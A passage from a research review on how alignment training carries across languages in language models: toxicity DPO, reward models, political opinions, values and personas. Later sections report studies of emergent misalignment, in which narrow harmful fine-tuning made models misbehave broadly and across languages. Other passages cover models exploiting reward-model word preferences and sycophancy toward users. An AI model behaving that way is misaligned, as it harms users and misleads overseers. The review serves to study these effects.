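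Suppose hostile text in English and Korean shares as much of its activation as the two versions of "Ice is cold" did, and the error signals match. Then an English training step that makes insults less likely has 90 per cent as much effect in Korean as in English. In the Cultramive example, the figure was 10 per cent.

Nobody seems to have directly compared how well facts and dispositions carry over, by teaching one model a new fact and a new disposition in English and measuring both in another language. The results of experiments on dispositions alone could also have other explanations. The model might have carried over only a writing style, or it might have learned a task, such as judging summaries, that it can also do in other languages.

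### Training against toxic text in English

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train models to favour a non-toxic continuation over a toxic one for each of 24,576 English prompts. After training, the models continued about 1,000 provocative prompts in each of 17 languages, 25 times per prompt. The table shows the share of prompts for which an automatic classifier rated at least one of the 25 continuations toxic.

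| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

English is one of the 17 languages, but it could account for at most 6 points of mGPT's 43-point drop. The larger models probably improved less because the researchers trained less than 2 per cent of those models' parameters, but all the parameters of the two smallest models.

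To explain the transfer, the researchers looked at the neurons in mGPT's multilayer perceptrons. Each perceptron's output is a sum over its neurons:

output = Σⱼ *f*(*k*ⱼ·*x*) *v*ⱼ

Here *x* is the incoming activation, *k*ⱼ determines what neuron *j* responds to, *v*ⱼ is the vector the neuron adds when it responds, and *f* is a fixed function that keeps large positive responses and suppresses negative ones. If toxic English and toxic Korean text both produce activations that point along *k*ⱼ, the neuron responds to both.

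The researchers trained a classifier on English comments and found the 100 neurons whose *v*ⱼ best matched its direction for toxicity. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts, and several raised the probability of related words in many languages at once. Lowering the activations of these 36 neurons, out of 196,608, reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on the classifier's scale of 0 to 1. DPO also lowered these neurons' activations in every language.

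These neurons nearly meet the working definition of an abstract concept, because changing them changes the outcome in every language tested. They existed before the English training, as the hypothesis predicts. But the experiment doesn't show that DPO works only through them. One way to test that would be to restore their original activations after DPO and see whether the toxicity returns. The neurons also aren't all specific to toxicity, since one mainly promotes words for women and femininity.

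The models may have partly learned to write in the style of a news report. After DPO, mGPT continued an English threat with "she said, according to the release", and the Spanish version with a report of a president confirming some deaths. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, noticed the same habit in other models trained on similar preference data. Before training, the least toxic continuations already treated the prompt as a quotation or a headline, and the DPO-trained models did this too. Switching to that style would adjust something the model already has in many languages, but it isn't the same as a general aversion to insults.

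The training method also matters. When Neplenbroek and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on just the preferred continuations, toxicity rose. DPO lowered it in all four chat models they trained, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, but sometimes also made a model switch languages. In one example, Llama 3.1's response to a German prompt was no longer toxic, but it was also no longer in German. Language switching can't explain the whole drop in toxicity, because the scores cover only text in the prompt's language and the two Aya models improved without switching more often.

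Their results for social bias are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on English text that counters stereotypes lowered bias scores in other languages, even for kinds of bias that the training data didn't cover. But two of the tests measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, and the ideal score is 50 per cent. A model that had become worse at the language and chose at random would also score 50 per cent, and the fine-tuning did sharply reduce accuracy on general knowledge questions.

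### Does sentence retrieval predict the transfer?

If the transfer depends on shared representations, it should be strongest for languages that align well with English. Li, Yong and Bach measured alignment with retrieval, the same kind of sentence-matching test that Shao and colleagues used, on 200 toxic prompts and averaged the accuracy over mGPT's layers. Languages with higher retrieval accuracy had larger drops in toxicity (correlation 0.73), so accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in these drops between languages. They found a similar relationship in Llama 2 and the larger BLOOM model.

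The drops were smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's training data. The amount of data could therefore explain both their poor retrieval and their weak transfer. Seven Romance and Germanic languages had the best retrieval and the largest drops, so the correlation may come largely from the difference between this group and the rest.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found the link only in Gemma 2 9B and its base version, and found the opposite relationship in Aya Expanse. They used the average similarity of translated sentences instead of retrieval accuracy, which may have weakened the result, since average similarity can be high even when unrelated sentences are also similar. A language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, predicted the drop in toxicity more consistently, with a moderate correlation for every model except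 the Aya ones.

A better test would be to improve alignment directly and see whether transfer improves too. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) did this with XLM-R on two tasks, labelling parts of speech and classifying sentences. Alignment training improved retrieval but didn't reliably improve performance on the tasks. A similar experiment on toxicity would show whether good retrieval helps cause the transfer or is only a sign that the model knows the language well.

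### Reward models across languages

Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use it to improve another model. With pairs of answers, the usual formula is

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where *r* is the reward model's score. An answer that scores 1 point higher should win about 73 per cent of the time.

*Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models in one language and used them in another. It tested summaries in six languages with a 3.7-billion-parameter model, and conversation in English, Spanish and Russian with a small version of Google's PaLM 2. In some language pairs, human judges preferred the resulting model's output to the original model's more than 70 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. Reusing a reward model from another language also worked slightly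 better than training a new one on translated ratings, with average win rates of 58.8 and 57.5 per cent respectively, according to an AI judge.

A reward model trained in a different language from the model it scored sometimes worked better than one trained in the same language. The researchers suggest that a reward model picks up accidental preferences for certain words, which a model writing in the same language can exploit. A model writing in Spanish can't easily exploit a preference for particular English words.

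This looks more like task transfer than a shared disposition. In one of the two methods, the reward model only picks the best of several answers from a model already trained in the target language, so no disposition passes into the model that writes them. Some of what transfers may just be a preference based on length. The conversation reward models sometimes predicted human preferences less well than a rule based only on length, and they agreed with that rule 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 56.6 per cent expected from their accuracies alone.

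### Political opinions and cultural values

Experiments that train opposite values can rule out more of these alternatives. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) used DPO to make Phi-3.5 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) more left-wing or more right-wing, with training data from English-language party manifestos. In the left-wing data, the preferred answer was to agree with left-wing statements and disagree with right-wing ones. The right-wing data reversed this. Each dataset had equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements, so a model couldn't succeed just by agreeing more often.

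The researchers then tested the models on 239 statements from European voting guides, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The models' answers mostly moved in the intended direction, by similar amounts in all five languages. The shift to the right was larger, since the models had started out left of centre. The clearest exception was Llama trained on right-wing views, whose answers about the welfare state differed significantly between languages.

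This is good evidence of a shared disposition. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) show in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* that even harmless fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, by an amount that depends on both the training and test languages. But such a general side effect should have moved the left-wing and right-wing versions in the same direction. The models' opinions also shifted when they wrote political summaries, so the change wasn't limited to answering "agree" or "disagree".

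However, all five languages use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training text. Weeber and colleagues expect that languages with less text would also be unlikely to differ from English, but they didn't test any. Toxicity training worked least well in the languages with the least text in mGPT's training data. Their experiment also doesn't identify the mechanism. Concepts such as environmental protection might have been shared from the start because the pretraining data included translations.

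Prompts that assign a political identity give mixed results. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), switching among 14 languages shifted the models' positions but usually kept the identities in the same order. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found less regular shifts with Argentine identities in English, Spanish and French. These identities may behave more like facts, because the model has to know what a label such as "peronista" stands for in each language.

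Training on text that contains values has less predictable effects than rewarding an opinion. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian text from sources that included the Bible, the Quran and Wikipedia. They then asked it to complete survey statements in 13 languages, such as whether it is "important" or "unimportant" to do interesting work. Between 7 and 43 per cent of the answers changed, but the direction of the change depended mostly on the test language. They also tried several news sources, and training on the supposedly neutral Reuters changed more answers than training on the others.

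The researchers also used a gradient-based attribution method to find the training examples behind each change. When training in two languages changed the same answer, fewer than 5 per cent of the most influential examples were translations of each other. If the message of a Bible verse had caused the change, its translation should often have ranked highly too. They suggest that the text's meaning may not be the main cause. The low figure could also reflect unstable rankings, a problem in earlier influence studies. Either way, the experiment shows that training in one language can disturb answers in another without passing on a value.

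### Narrow harmful habits

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In the original example, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn only the narrow task, but that becoming broadly misaligned is a more stable and efficient solution. If this is also true across languages, a model might learn to misbehave in every language more easily than in English alone.

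*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English text. The model became misaligned to some degree in all eight languages tested, including Turkish, Hindi, Hausa and Yoruba. The effect was stronger in languages whose representations overlapped more with a direction in the activations that seems to represent misalignment in general.

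A shared writing style is a less likely explanation here, because the bad behaviour has to appear in answers on subjects unrelated to the training. But a model that is weak in Yoruba might give a strange answer that looks harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore defines emergent misalignment as a genuine change in behaviour that produces harmful content outside the training subject.

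The shared direction may represent a kind of character. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) found that a persona direction causes emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models. A persona that the model can adopt in any language would also explain how an English story like the Hal scene could affect the model's answer to the Korean shutdown query.

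In *Personality Vector* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on English dialogue that expressed a personality trait, then added the resulting change in parameters to separate Korean and Chinese models. The models' traits shifted in the intended direction, so the change didn't depend on English words alone. Some of the shift could still be style, since an extraverted character may simply write more enthusiastically.

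### Is the persona the same in every language?

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, compared Qwen3-32B's assistant persona across languages. For each of 31 languages, they averaged the model's activations when it answered as itself and subtracted the average when it played other characters. The cosine similarity between the resulting direction and the English one ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and averaged 0.743.

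If training moved the model one unit along the English direction and shifted activations in other languages by the same vector, Swahili activations would move only 0.378 units along the Swahili direction. Measurement noise explains little of the gap. Two separate English measurements had a similarity of 0.969 and two Swahili ones 0.886, so correcting for noise would raise 0.378 only to about 0.41. Languages with more web text generally had directions closer to the English one, although Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of 0.62.

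The difference in behaviour was smaller than the angles suggest. Pushing the model away from its assistant persona with a language's own direction raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English direction did, so even a partly matching direction can have much of the same effect. But these measurements come from a finished model whose developers may have trained its persona in many languages, so they don't show how far training in English alone would carry over.

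In comparisons of finished models, an effect of culture can also look like an effect of language. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) found that sycophancy, or agreeing too readily with users, was more common across six models in languages with little training data. The rate was 11 to 36 percentage points higher in the least represented languages. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) separated the two effects by comparing English prompts with literal Hindi translations and with versions adapted to Indian culture. Cultural adaptation accounted for 14 points of the increase in sycophancy and the Hindi language for only 2, which is equivalent to one answer in the set of 50 prompts.
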